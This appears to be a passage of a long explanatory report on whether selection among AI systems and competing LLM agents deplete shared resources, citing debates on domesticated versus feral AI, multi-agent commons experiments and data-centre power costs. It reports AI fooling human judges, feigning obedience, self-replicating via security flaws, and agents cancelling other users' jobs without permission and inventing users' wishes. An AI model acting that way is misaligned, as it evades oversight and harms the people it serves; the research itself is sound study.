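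Electricity always has a market price, and using it harms no outsiders. The economy still fails because buyers do not notice that a machine is making slightly too many copies. An extra charge on electricity would not help, since faulty and normal machines use the same amount. Even when every resource has a price, prices can fail to protect people if nobody can see what the machines do with those resources.

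### Testing the assumptions

The theorem predicts the direction of change but not its speed. With errors of up to 0.1, the fastest-growing hidden fault doubles its share in about 140 generations. If the largest error is 0.01, doubling takes about 14,000 generations, which is more than 1,000 years at one generation a month. Better monitoring does not prevent the disaster in the model, but it could delay it so long that nobody would need to worry about it.

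The result also depends on how measurement errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that errors become smoothly rarer as they approach the maximum size. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine with 0.01 extra copies would have a 5% chance of exposure, and its line would shrink by 4% per generation. Lines with smaller faults would shrink too. Buyers in the model judge each machine by a single reading, but developers who run thousands of copies of one program can average their measurements. Averaging 10,000 readings would reduce the typical error in the example from 0.04 to 0.0004, making a fault of 0.01 easy to detect.

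Another assumption is that machines install their own software on the machines they build. AI companies usually store a model as a file, copy it onto their computers, and can check that every copy is identical. The evolutionary model becomes more relevant when AI systems help design or train their successors, because a slight change in behaviour could then pass from one version to the next without anyone choosing it.

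The model also has no government and nobody who can replace the software. People keep buying the same machines even as their consumption falls to nothing. In practice, they could go back to an earlier version of the software, or a regulator could require one.

The theorem applies less directly to resource use. An AI system that uses slightly more water than it needs may also go unnoticed, but using water does not by itself create more copies of the system. In Ely and Szentes's economy, the waste consists of extra copies, so it spreads automatically. Ash's pumping spreads only because it lowers the price of a service that customers want.

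### Selection by human judges

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) comes closer to the model Cowen asked for. In it, AI systems design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive. That amount is the system's fitness.

Under these rules, fitness does not have to rise. A program could design a worse one, which designs a worse one still, and if there are no other lines of descent, people have nothing better to choose. Long-run success depends on how good a system's descendants are at designing successful descendants of their own. Suppose people let one program leave ten copies, but each of those and every later copy leaves only one. Another program leaves five copies, each of which leaves five more, and so on. In the third generation, the first line has 10 members and the second has 125.

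Harris also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. Under these assumptions, the population comes to consist almost entirely of the fittest kind of program that the process can reach.

Whether selection among AI systems is good for people depends on what people reward. If systems gain fitness both through real ability and by fooling their judges, selection favours both. For example, if judges give up to 10 points for useful work and can be tricked into giving 3 more, the winner will do both and score 13. Harris suggests basing decisions on objective tests instead of human impressions, and keeping fitness bounded.

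An objective test can still leave out environmental harm. If people choose AI systems by their accuracy on a fixed set of problems, flattery won't help a system get chosen, but heavy computing might, and accuracy doesn't measure the water used or the pollution from the power station.

Harris also shows that even a population with the best possible average fitness can be dangerous if there is no limit to how much harm a system can do, because a shrinking minority can do growing damage. For example, if the share of harmful systems halves each generation but the damage each one does triples, total damage rises by half every generation. The model leaves out communication between AI systems and any adjustment of their designs to what people or other systems do, so it doesn't cover systems that learn to cooperate or to manipulate the rules.

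### Domesticated and feral AI

Since people decide which AI systems to keep, animal breeding may be a better comparison than natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make this their main objection to Hendrycks. Biologists usually call an animal population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates.

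Dog breeding meets all three requirements for selection, yet breeders have produced many gentle and obedient dogs, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks establishes selection in this broad sense, then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody is choosing which variants reproduce. They consider AI systems still domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild.

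They also argue that AI development differs from natural selection in how traits are passed on. Animals inherit their traits from their parents, usually with small changes, while AI companies borrow ideas from one another and sometimes replace a design completely. Both practices weaken the link between one version's success and the traits of the next.

One reply is that a clever AI system might work out what its breeders want and pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish system would do this, but point out that it would have to be selfish already, so the reply cannot explain how selection makes systems selfish. They leave aside the possibility that selfish behaviour arises in some other way, such as when a system discovers that staying switched on helps with almost any task.

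Something can be domesticated and still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich give the examples of fighting dogs and of weapons that an army selects for their ability to kill. Both do what the people who selected them want, and this harms other people.

The same is true of shared resources, where the breeding comparison offers little reassurance. The animals on Hardin's pasture were domesticated and under the herders' control, and the herders ruined the grass by breeding and grazing them as intended. If Ash selects AI systems that cut its costs, and pumping groundwater cuts its costs, it will end up with an obedient system that pumps a lot of groundwater. Better control over AI systems would not remove Ash's incentive to pump, and might even help it pump more efficiently.

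### What happened to aircraft and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich also point to dangerous technologies that became safer under competition. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, so they investigate accidents thoroughly and advertise their safety records. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

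Early critics of nuclear power predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety. Nuclear power is now one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, even counting its accidents. Some analysts think its safety rules are now so strict that they slow down a technology that could reduce air pollution.

These cases show that competition does not always make a technology more dangerous, but they give less reason to expect that it will protect shared resources. Airline passengers are on board when an aircraft crashes, so they have a strong reason to pay for safety, and they have some idea which airlines are safe. People who live under a flight path suffer from the noise but cannot punish a noisy airline by switching to another one. Nuclear power is better evidence about regulation than about markets, because strict rules and the penalties for breaking them affected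 what operators could gain by neglecting safety. Boudry and Friederich themselves list regulation, liability and consumers' wish for safety as conditions for a good result.

AI may also be harder to regulate. Inspectors of nuclear reactors can concentrate on known types of failure, such as a loss of coolant, while a general AI system can go wrong in as many ways as people can use it. Engineers also understand less of what happens inside an AI system than inside a reactor. Boudry and Friederich reply that people bred plants and animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics, though there were accidents, such as new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

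The comparison with reactors may still hold for resource use. An inspector can read the water meter at a data centre without understanding an AI model. It is harder to measure the delay a driverless car causes other drivers, or to find out which company's program overloaded a website.

### The 2026 debate about evolvable AI

In an April 2026 paper in *PNAS*, the journal of the American National Academy of Sciences, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels renewed the warning about selection, focusing on what they called evolvable AI. The abstract, which The Living Library reprinted, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. These correspond roughly to domesticated and feral AI.

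In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, summarises the paper's argument that AI systems and people draw on the same resources, so a system that copies itself efficiently will eventually divert some that people need to survive. The system does not have to be more intelligent than people to do this, just as the rabies virus can manipulate the behaviour of mammals despite being far simpler than they are.

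The biologists' main objection to the breeding comparison is that farmers selected animals for traits such as milk or wool, which did not make the animals harder to control, while developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might make them harder to control. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers have spent decades selecting chess programs for better play without making them harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only choose moves in a game, while an AI agent may be able to spend money or start other programs.

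Another objection is that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a published model, and users may select for traits that its developer tried to remove. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred animals without a central plan. Their varied tastes produced many kinds of dog, so a variety of users should make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish.

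This reply works less well for shared resources. Dog owners wanted different things, but nearly all buyers of AI services want them to be cheap, fast and accurate. If using groundwater makes a service cheaper, thousands of independent buyers will favour the same water-intensive system, even if they don't know about the water.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warned that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that this would make feral AI hard to eliminate, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Even a stalemate would be wasteful, though, since attackers and defenders would both need computers and electricity.

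In a letter published in *PNAS* in July, Boudry argued that the biologists had overstated how close AI was to uncontrolled evolution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which language models exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other computers. They accepted that evolution had not produced these abilities, but argued that they could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

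Müller and colleagues therefore called for precaution. They argued that if expert opinion includes the possible collapse of society, governments should prepare for the worst outcome within that range. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objected that precaution can also cause harm. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. But Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides are closer on policy than this dispute suggests. In another letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) asked for measurable thresholds, because regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems unless they know when an AI system has crossed from one to the other.

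The distinction between domesticated and feral systems matters for shared resources mainly because it determines which remedies are available. A domesticated system has an owner, and a government can charge the owner for water or order the owner to stop pumping it. A feral system running on hijacked computers would not be billed for anything it used. Malware that mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers already works somewhat like this, although criminals write it and collect the money. Good evidence shows that AI systems can copy themselves, but the evidence that they will form a lasting feral population is much weaker. Meanwhile, ordinary companies can overuse shared resources.

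### How selection treats overuse in nature

Even if AI did evolve as animals and viruses do, it would not necessarily destroy what it depends on. Boudry notes that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less deadly. This partly reflects what we can observe, since a parasite that killed all its hosts would have died out with them. Selection favours whatever spreads, mild or not, and harming the host can help or hinder spreading.

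Suppose a mild strain of a virus infects one new host a week and its host lives for ten weeks on average. A middle strain infects three a week for five weeks, and the harshest infects five a week for two weeks. Over the whole infection, the mild strain reaches 10 new hosts, the middle strain 15, and the harshest 10. The middle strain outcompetes the others in the long run, as long as a host can carry only one strain at a time.

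The result changes at the start of an outbreak, when uninfected hosts are plentiful and the fastest-growing strain wins. For every 100 cases, the harshest strain adds 500 new ones a week and loses about 50, while the middle strain adds 300 and loses about 20, so the harshest strain grows faster. An expanding market may favor the fastest-growing AI systems in the same way.

In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to control its rabbits, and it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Mosquitoes carry the virus from one rabbit to another, and a rabbit that died quickly gave them little time to pick it up. Within a few years, the most common strains let rabbits live longer and killed about 70% to 95% of them. Selection had reduced the harm, but it favored the strains that spread best, and those still killed most of the rabbits they infected.

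Selection can also drive a population to extinction, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. A greedy variant spreads because it does better than its neighbours, but the population cannot survive once most of its members are greedy. Mats Gyllenberg, Kalle Parvinen and other mathematical biologists have found that this happens only if the population collapses suddenly. In a gradual decline, a variant that could not survive on its own would have fewer and fewer restrained neighbours to exploit, and it would stop spreading before the population died out. The most dangerous shared resources are therefore those that seem healthy until they fail. A coastal aquifer, for example, may supply good water for decades and then turn salty as seawater moves in.

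Laboratory experiments have produced both outcomes. The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* survives starvation by gathering into groups in which some cells turn into hardy spores. Some strains, called cheats, make few spores alone but more than their share when mixed with cooperative cells. In 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed cheats with normal bacteria and put them through repeated cycles of starvation and growth. Some cheats persisted without doing much damage, some died out while the normal bacteria survived, and some caused the whole population to collapse.

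Benjamin Kerr and colleagues showed in 2006 that the outcome can depend on how easily a greedy variant can move. They grew bacteria in plates of wells, added a virus that kills them, and used a robot to move samples between wells. When viruses could reach only neighbouring wells, more restrained ones did well, because a greedy virus soon ran out of bacteria and had few places to go. Greedy viruses took over when they could reach any well, because after using up the bacteria in one they could find more elsewhere.

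If Ash can keep opening data centres in new valleys, it resembles the virus that can reach any well, except that Ash's neighbours can sue it.

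## What AI agents do when they share a resource

AI agents can deplete a shared resource even without market selection for the greediest ones, if each agent already takes too much when serving its own user. Researchers have tested this by giving fixed groups of agents something to share, such as a simulated lake, a battery, a pair of roads or a computing budget.

### Fishing in a simulated lake

The best-known test is GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five language-model agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, find out what everyone took, and talk it over. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish never recover.

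A full lake can supply 50 tons of fish a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. If the agents stay within this limit, each catches 120 tons in a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons and nothing afterwards.

Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested used up the shared resource. The researchers ran each model five times on each of three versions of the task, including one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories on a river. All three versions used the same arithmetic. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never kept it going that long, and most of those eight used up everything in the first month.

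When agents running the four most successful models could no longer talk to one another, overuse rose by about 22%. This fits Ostrom's observation that users who cannot communicate tend to overuse what they share. But the agreements were fragile. In another test, a newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, with instructions to maximise its own profit and no knowledge of what had happened before. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, although in some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

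Many of the failures seem to come from poor foresight. Models that were better at working out how much the group could safely take kept the resource going longer. Piatti and colleagues added a line to each agent's memory saying the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. With this line, groups lasted four months longer on average. The researchers based it on a moral question, "What if everybody does that?" But it also gave the agents the exact sustainable limit, so some of the improvement may come from sparing them the calculation.

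The first month's catch usually decides the outcome. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the fishery experiment with additional models. Groups that caught more than 70% of the fish in the first month typically collapsed within two months, while those that caught less than half lasted the year. The remaining fish double each month, up to the lake's capacity of 100 tons, so the stock recovers to only 60 tons after a catch of 70 but recovers fully after a catch of 50.

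### An energy reserve that ran dry

Agents might take all the fish from a shared lake because each wants to catch them before the others do, or because they don't think far enough ahead. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' behaviour with a calculation that helps to separate these explanations.

Four agents each managed one site's electricity, which was in surplus by day and short at night. Each site needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and could store 7.25 kWh of its daytime surplus in its own battery. For the remaining 2.75 kWh, the agent could draw on a shared reserve, switch off up to 3 kWh of less important equipment, or use expensive grid power. Each agent was told to keep its own site supplied for as long as the run lasted, and was warned that heavy use of the reserve would reduce its future capacity for everyone. The agents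 could not communicate or see what the others took.

The reserve refilled each day according to

refill = rS(1 − S/K),

where S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity, initially 60 kWh, and r sets the speed. The refill is largest when the reserve is half full, which is where every run began, and zero when it is empty. Together the agents wanted 11 kWh a night. The researchers changed r so that the largest possible refill was above, equal to or below this amount.

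Each setting had ten runs with four copies of the same model. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average over 24 rounds. The last two columns come from the calculation, in which every user cares only about its own supply.

| Largest daily refill | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Selfish, impatient users | Selfish, patient users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
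| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% | 36% | 0% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% | 58% | 0% |

When the reserve refilled at the slowest rate, the agents practically emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs. This hurt the agents themselves, since more than 90% of the grid power they needed came in the second half of the run. With the reserve half full, a small cut in their combined use of about 2 kWh a night, or 0.5 kWh each, would have been enough to prevent this.

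The patient users in the calculation value each round 95% as much as the one before, so electricity ten rounds ahead matters to them about 60% as much as electricity now. They preserve the reserve at every refill rate. The impatient users value each round 90% as much as the one before, so electricity ten rounds ahead matters only 35% as much, and they drain the reserve about as badly as Grok did.

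This points to short-sightedness more than to rivalry, because the patient users are rivals too. Each has an incentive to let the others do the saving, and each bears only part of the damage it causes, as in the shared database. They hold back because damage to the reserve builds up. When r is at its lowest and the reserve is down to 15 kWh, each extra kWh left in it adds about 0.3 kWh to the next day's refill, so even a selfish user can gain from leaving energy there if it is willing to wait.

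The comparison has weaknesses. The calculation considers only users with fixed habits, such as always requesting the same fraction of what they could, and users who can adjust from round to round might behave worse. In a further test with a faster refill but higher demand, all three models also drained the reserve much more than the impatient users did. The models' average shortfalls were 63% to 72%, compared with 19% for the impatient users. Impatience alone may not fully explain the overuse, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that weak planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern.

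Making the models reason for longer helped only Gemini. When the resource refilled most slowly, Gemini's shortfall fell from 46% to 10%, while GPT and Grok did no better than before. Direct advice may work more reliably. Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences sustained a shared resource better than short-sighted ones.

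Foresight protects a shared resource only if those who use it suffer enough of the damage themselves. It would not protect the valley's aquifer, because Ash profits from its pumping every year, no matter how far ahead it looks.

### More capable agents and scarce capacity

In GovSim, the larger models shared better, as we would expect if short-sightedness is the problem. But *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports that more sophisticated agents made overload worse when capacity was scarce.

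Seven agents competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. Each round, every agent tried to get access or held back, without knowing the capacity. Each agent contained a small language model that read how many agents had tried in recent rounds and predicted the next number. A program turned the prediction into a probability of trying. In the more sophisticated groups, the agents ran different models and learned from experience whether to follow their model's prediction or do the opposite. In the most sophisticated version, they also formed factions with similar agents.

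When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, the simplest groups overloaded it least, but when it had room for more than half, the most sophisticated groups almost never overloaded it.

This happens because agents that learn from the same history start to act together. In the version with factions, they usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. Three agents that try to use the resource together overload it if it can serve two, but not if it can serve four. Factions even reduced overload under scarcity, by about 12 percentage points at a capacity of two, because they kept the agents from forming a single group of six or seven.

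The study's title overstates what it tested. "Intelligence" meant variety, learning and factions, and the models had at most 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than commercial systems have. The simplest agents also had an advantage because the researcher had built the right answer into them. They tried to use the resource at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. When capacity is scarce, acting at random with a well-chosen probability can beat learning from a shared history.

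*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports a companion experiment in which four agents running on commercial models shared a resource with room for two. Groups of larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models did so in 53.8%. If each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to use the resource, they would have overloaded it in 31% of rounds. Mori and Johnson caution that the runs with large and small models may also have differed in the personalities assigned to the agents and in how randomness was added.

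Coin tossing is also a demanding standard, because the scoring did not reward it. An agent scored a point if it requested the resource when there was room or held back when there was an overload. If all four agents make requests at random, at a rate that none of them can gain by changing alone, each requests the resource 65% of the time and they overload it in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as this, so their overloads may be due more to the scoring than to poor reasoning.

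Other evidence on capability is mixed. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), Yadav, Black and Sourbut tested eight models on a task where a model lost nothing by helping others. Capability did not predict cooperation. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50%. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports better results for newer models. Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint outcome in five of seven kinds of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in four.

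The hardest games in that study required players to choose different actions, a problem that crowded resources constantly pose. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's *DPBench* (2026), agents had to take shared resources to do their work. When all of them acted at once, groups running five leading models deadlocked, with agents stuck waiting for one another, in 25% to 90% of runs, compared with 13% for agents choosing at random. When the agents took turns, three of the five models never deadlocked.

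### A warning that filled one road

Agents can crowd a resource even when each would gain by going elsewhere. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, commute by one of two identical roads. A road used by n of the N drivers takes

20 + 80n/N minutes.

If the drivers split evenly, everyone takes 60 minutes. The researchers changed only the message that the agents received each day.

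| Daily message | Average travel time |
| --- | --- |
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |

With no message, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the congestion moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% of them used the same road. They apparently expected the others to take the road it recommended, so they avoided that road, which stayed nearly empty. When 47 agents used one road and three used the other, an agent on the crowded road took 95 minutes but could have taken 26 by switching alone. None of the ten groups escaped this imbalance within 100 rounds.

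This happened because the agents ran on the same model, read the same message and drew the same conclusion. Greed and impatience can't explain it, since a selfish driver who thought only about the next trip would have switched. Groups of 20 people who received the tip and warning averaged about 62 minutes. Some people regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced. Giving the agents different information also helped. When the researchers warned five agents in a group of 20 and gave the rest only the travel times, the average was 65 minutes, compared with 71 when they warned none.

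The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before answering, its average with the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck on one road even when given only the tip. The prompt may have encouraged this behaviour, because it always asked agents to consider how others might react.

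When people and agents shared the roads, people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. Unlike Ash's pumping, the agents' mistake mainly hurts their own users. Users who notice it have a good reason to switch agents, so competition could help correct it.

### Jobs that queued beside an idle server

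The same crowding can leave a resource underused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents sent computing jobs to two servers before a deadline. Server A could complete six jobs a round and server B could complete two. Server A had just recovered from an outage, but an outdated status report still listed it as unavailable.

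In the final round, with nine jobs left, the researchers showed every agent a record of a successful request at A. The agents could now complete eight jobs if they spread out, but nearly all agents running four of the five models chose A, so their groups completed six jobs and left B idle. Groups running the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to B and completed 4.9 on average. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%, a group would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

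An agent could improve the result without sacrificing anything. If the other eight all went to A, an agent that joined them had a two-in-three chance of finishing its job, while one that went to B was certain to finish.

Giving each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for, fixed much of the problem in two models. The average number of completed jobs rose from 6 to 7.25 with GPT-6.1 Sol and from about 5 to 7.25 with Gemini. Giving every agent in a group the same number worked much less well, and made Sol's result worse. This suggests that the different numbers helped by making otherwise identical prompts differ. With Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, however, nearly all the agents still went to A even when their numbers were different.

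Crowding does no harm if there is enough room or time. When Haiku and Luna had only six jobs left, or a second round in which to finish, they lost nothing by choosing the same server. Total demand alone is not enough to predict whether agents will overload a resource, because a group that uses less than the combined capacity of two power lines could still overload one of them.

### Separate agents against one coordinator

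Most of these experiments are simple games. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used more realistic tasks and compared two ways of serving the same people. In one, a single coordinator agent acted for everyone. In the other, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could usually message one another.

There were four settings. Researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Programmers needed to test and merge code before a release, with only one or two test machines. Patients sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Groups of friends or travellers shared a food order or a booking.

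The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, then Claude Sonnet 5. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often the clinic both gave an urgent patient an appointment in time and rebooked the patient who had to give up a slot.

| Setting | One coordinator | Separate agents | Separate agents with added guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
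| Computing budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | Better at every group size |
| Merging code | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | 97%, 97% |
| Clinic | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% | 95%, 92% |

For shared orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured individual users' requests about twice as often as the separate agents did. These included requests to order only a side dish or to eat early because of a medication schedule.

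In the computing setting, many agents did nothing, and others used tokens on work they never finished. The share of Sonnet agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same task, so a group can get a better result while harming particular users.

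In the clinic, agents often had the information they needed but did not act on it. Opus agents tended to book an urgent patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet agents often offered an alternative, such as a waiting list. Opus agents succeeded 81% of the time when they had only shared patient notes, compared with 69.5% when they could also send one another direct messages.

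When agents shared an order, the agent that placed it had almost always received the important request, but in about a third to a half of the runs it had not read the request before ordering. Paliskara and colleagues also found that agents often made up claims about what people wanted, but could not show that these claims caused the failures.

### Leaders, instructions and technical limits

The right remedy depended on the cause. In the computing setting, the researchers added a team lead, an agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. A lead told to rank jobs by value got better results than the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not in groups of 16. In the code setting, teams did best when every agent knew the priority order and the lead announced which change to drop. Opus agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead.

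Clinic agents did better when instructed not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to use information from relatives, and to make the booking before ending the call. They then scored higher than the coordinator, but the comparison favours them because the coordinator did not have the extra guidance. The result is good evidence that instructions can fix much of the problem, but weaker evidence that separate agents with these instructions are better than a coordinator.

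For the shared orders, a program that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages worked better than allowing only a lead agent to place it. The researchers reran cases in which separate agents had failed. With Opus, 45.5% of the reruns succeeded with no other change, 47.4% when only a lead agent could place the order, and 73.1% with the block. With Sonnet, the block raised the success rate from 30.3% to 62.3%.

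A coordinator takes every user's losses into account, as a single owner of a shared database would. Colleagues who share a budget may accept a coordinator, but competing firms have less reason to let one agent decide how much electricity or water each of them gets. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) argues that agents sharing a resource could benefit from electing a leader, but rival firms would still have to make their agents obey that leader.

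### Conditions outside the laboratory

Many real resources already have rules that the experiments left out. Computing services limit each customer's requests, grids charge for electricity, and clinics have staff who can overrule a bad booking. The experiments show how agents may behave when such rules are missing or too weak, but not how often that happens. They also cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for a real grid, because small changes to a message, a model or the amount of spare capacity changed the results so much.

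The agents in most of the crowding experiments were copies of one model with nearly identical instructions, so they probably acted more alike than a real population would. A mix of models might spread demand better, but Ezaki and colleagues did not test this in their road experiments, and Johnson's mixed groups did poorly when capacity was scarce. Real agents may also keep longer records, negotiate or ask their users for help. Yet the agents in *Worse Together* did worse than a coordinator, even though they ran on much stronger models than the GovSim agents did and could usually communicate.

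Competition may remove failures that harm an agent's own user but preserve those that harm other people. A user may replace an agent that wastes their time by staying on a crowded road, but give a good review to one that cancels a stranger's job to make room for the user's work.

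## Electricity, water and air in the competition to build AI

Most of the agents in these experiments drew on resources that had no price. But AI companies pay for almost all of their electricity, part of the strain they put on the grid, some of the water they use and very little of the air pollution they cause. Competition can therefore lead them to save one resource and waste another.

### Electricity and the value of speed

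Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, less than 2% of the world's total. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that they would use about 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI accounts for about three-quarters of the projected increase. Other demand is growing too, and the agency expects global electricity use to nearly double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*. Data centres cluster in a few regions, so their local share can be much higher. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that they already use 4% to 5% of American electricity and could use 9% to 17% by 2030, according to one projection.

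The third of the five conditions is that others bear most of the cost. The electricity itself does not meet this condition, because the operator pays for every kilowatt-hour and so has a reason to use less.

Firms have a good reason to save power, but a stronger incentive to get connected quickly. In the region run by PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, wholesale power cost an average of $116.53 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, according to Utility Dive (2026). At that price, running one megawatt of equipment all year costs about $1 million. Gaffney cites an estimate by the data firm Cleanview that AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. A firm that opens a data centre a month earlier therefore gains $0.8 million to $1 million in revenue per megawatt, nearly as much as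 it spends on electricity in a year.

### Capacity auctions in the eastern United States

A grid needs enough power stations for the hottest and coldest days of the year, including some that stand idle most of the time. PJM pays for them through capacity auctions. Owners offer to have their power stations available in a future year, and PJM buys enough capacity to cover the peak it expects plus a reserve, paying every station it chooses the same price. Electricity suppliers pay the bill and pass it on to their customers.

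| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day | Total value | Reserve obtained | Reserve target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

These figures come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). A temporary cap held down the last three prices. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) reports that the latest auction would have totaled $29.7 billion without the cap. The totals overstate what customers pay, because some suppliers own power stations or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price.

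Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated the auctions without data centres. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the latest total to data centres, and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the total over four auctions. PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts, so these sums include the cost of data centres not yet built. Some of the forecast demand never appears. In the summer of 2025, three utility areas did not see the large new loads they had forecast, while two others came in 12% and 14% above their forecasts.

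The forecasting figures are from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator. The report also shows how a little extra demand can raise everyone's bill. In the auction for 2026/27, new large loads increased the amount of capacity bought by only 0.7% but the total payment by 82.1%. Suppose a market buys 100 units at $10 each. A new customer wants one more, and the only seller left asks for $18. Every seller gets the same price, so the total rises from $1,000 to $1,818. The new customer pays $18 of the increase, and the other customers pay the remaining $800.

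Data centres are only one cause of the higher prices. The monitor estimates that without the new loads, the auction for 2025/26 would still have cost about $5.4 billion, more than twice as much as the year before. PJM had also changed how it rates the reliability of power stations, which reduced the capacity on offer. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that errors in PJM's model of supply and demand cost its 66 million residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm sells energy data to industry clients. Its estimate doesn't refute the monitor's, because the two may count some of the same costs. If the bill is high because demand grew in a badly designed market, either removing that demand or fixing the design would lower it.

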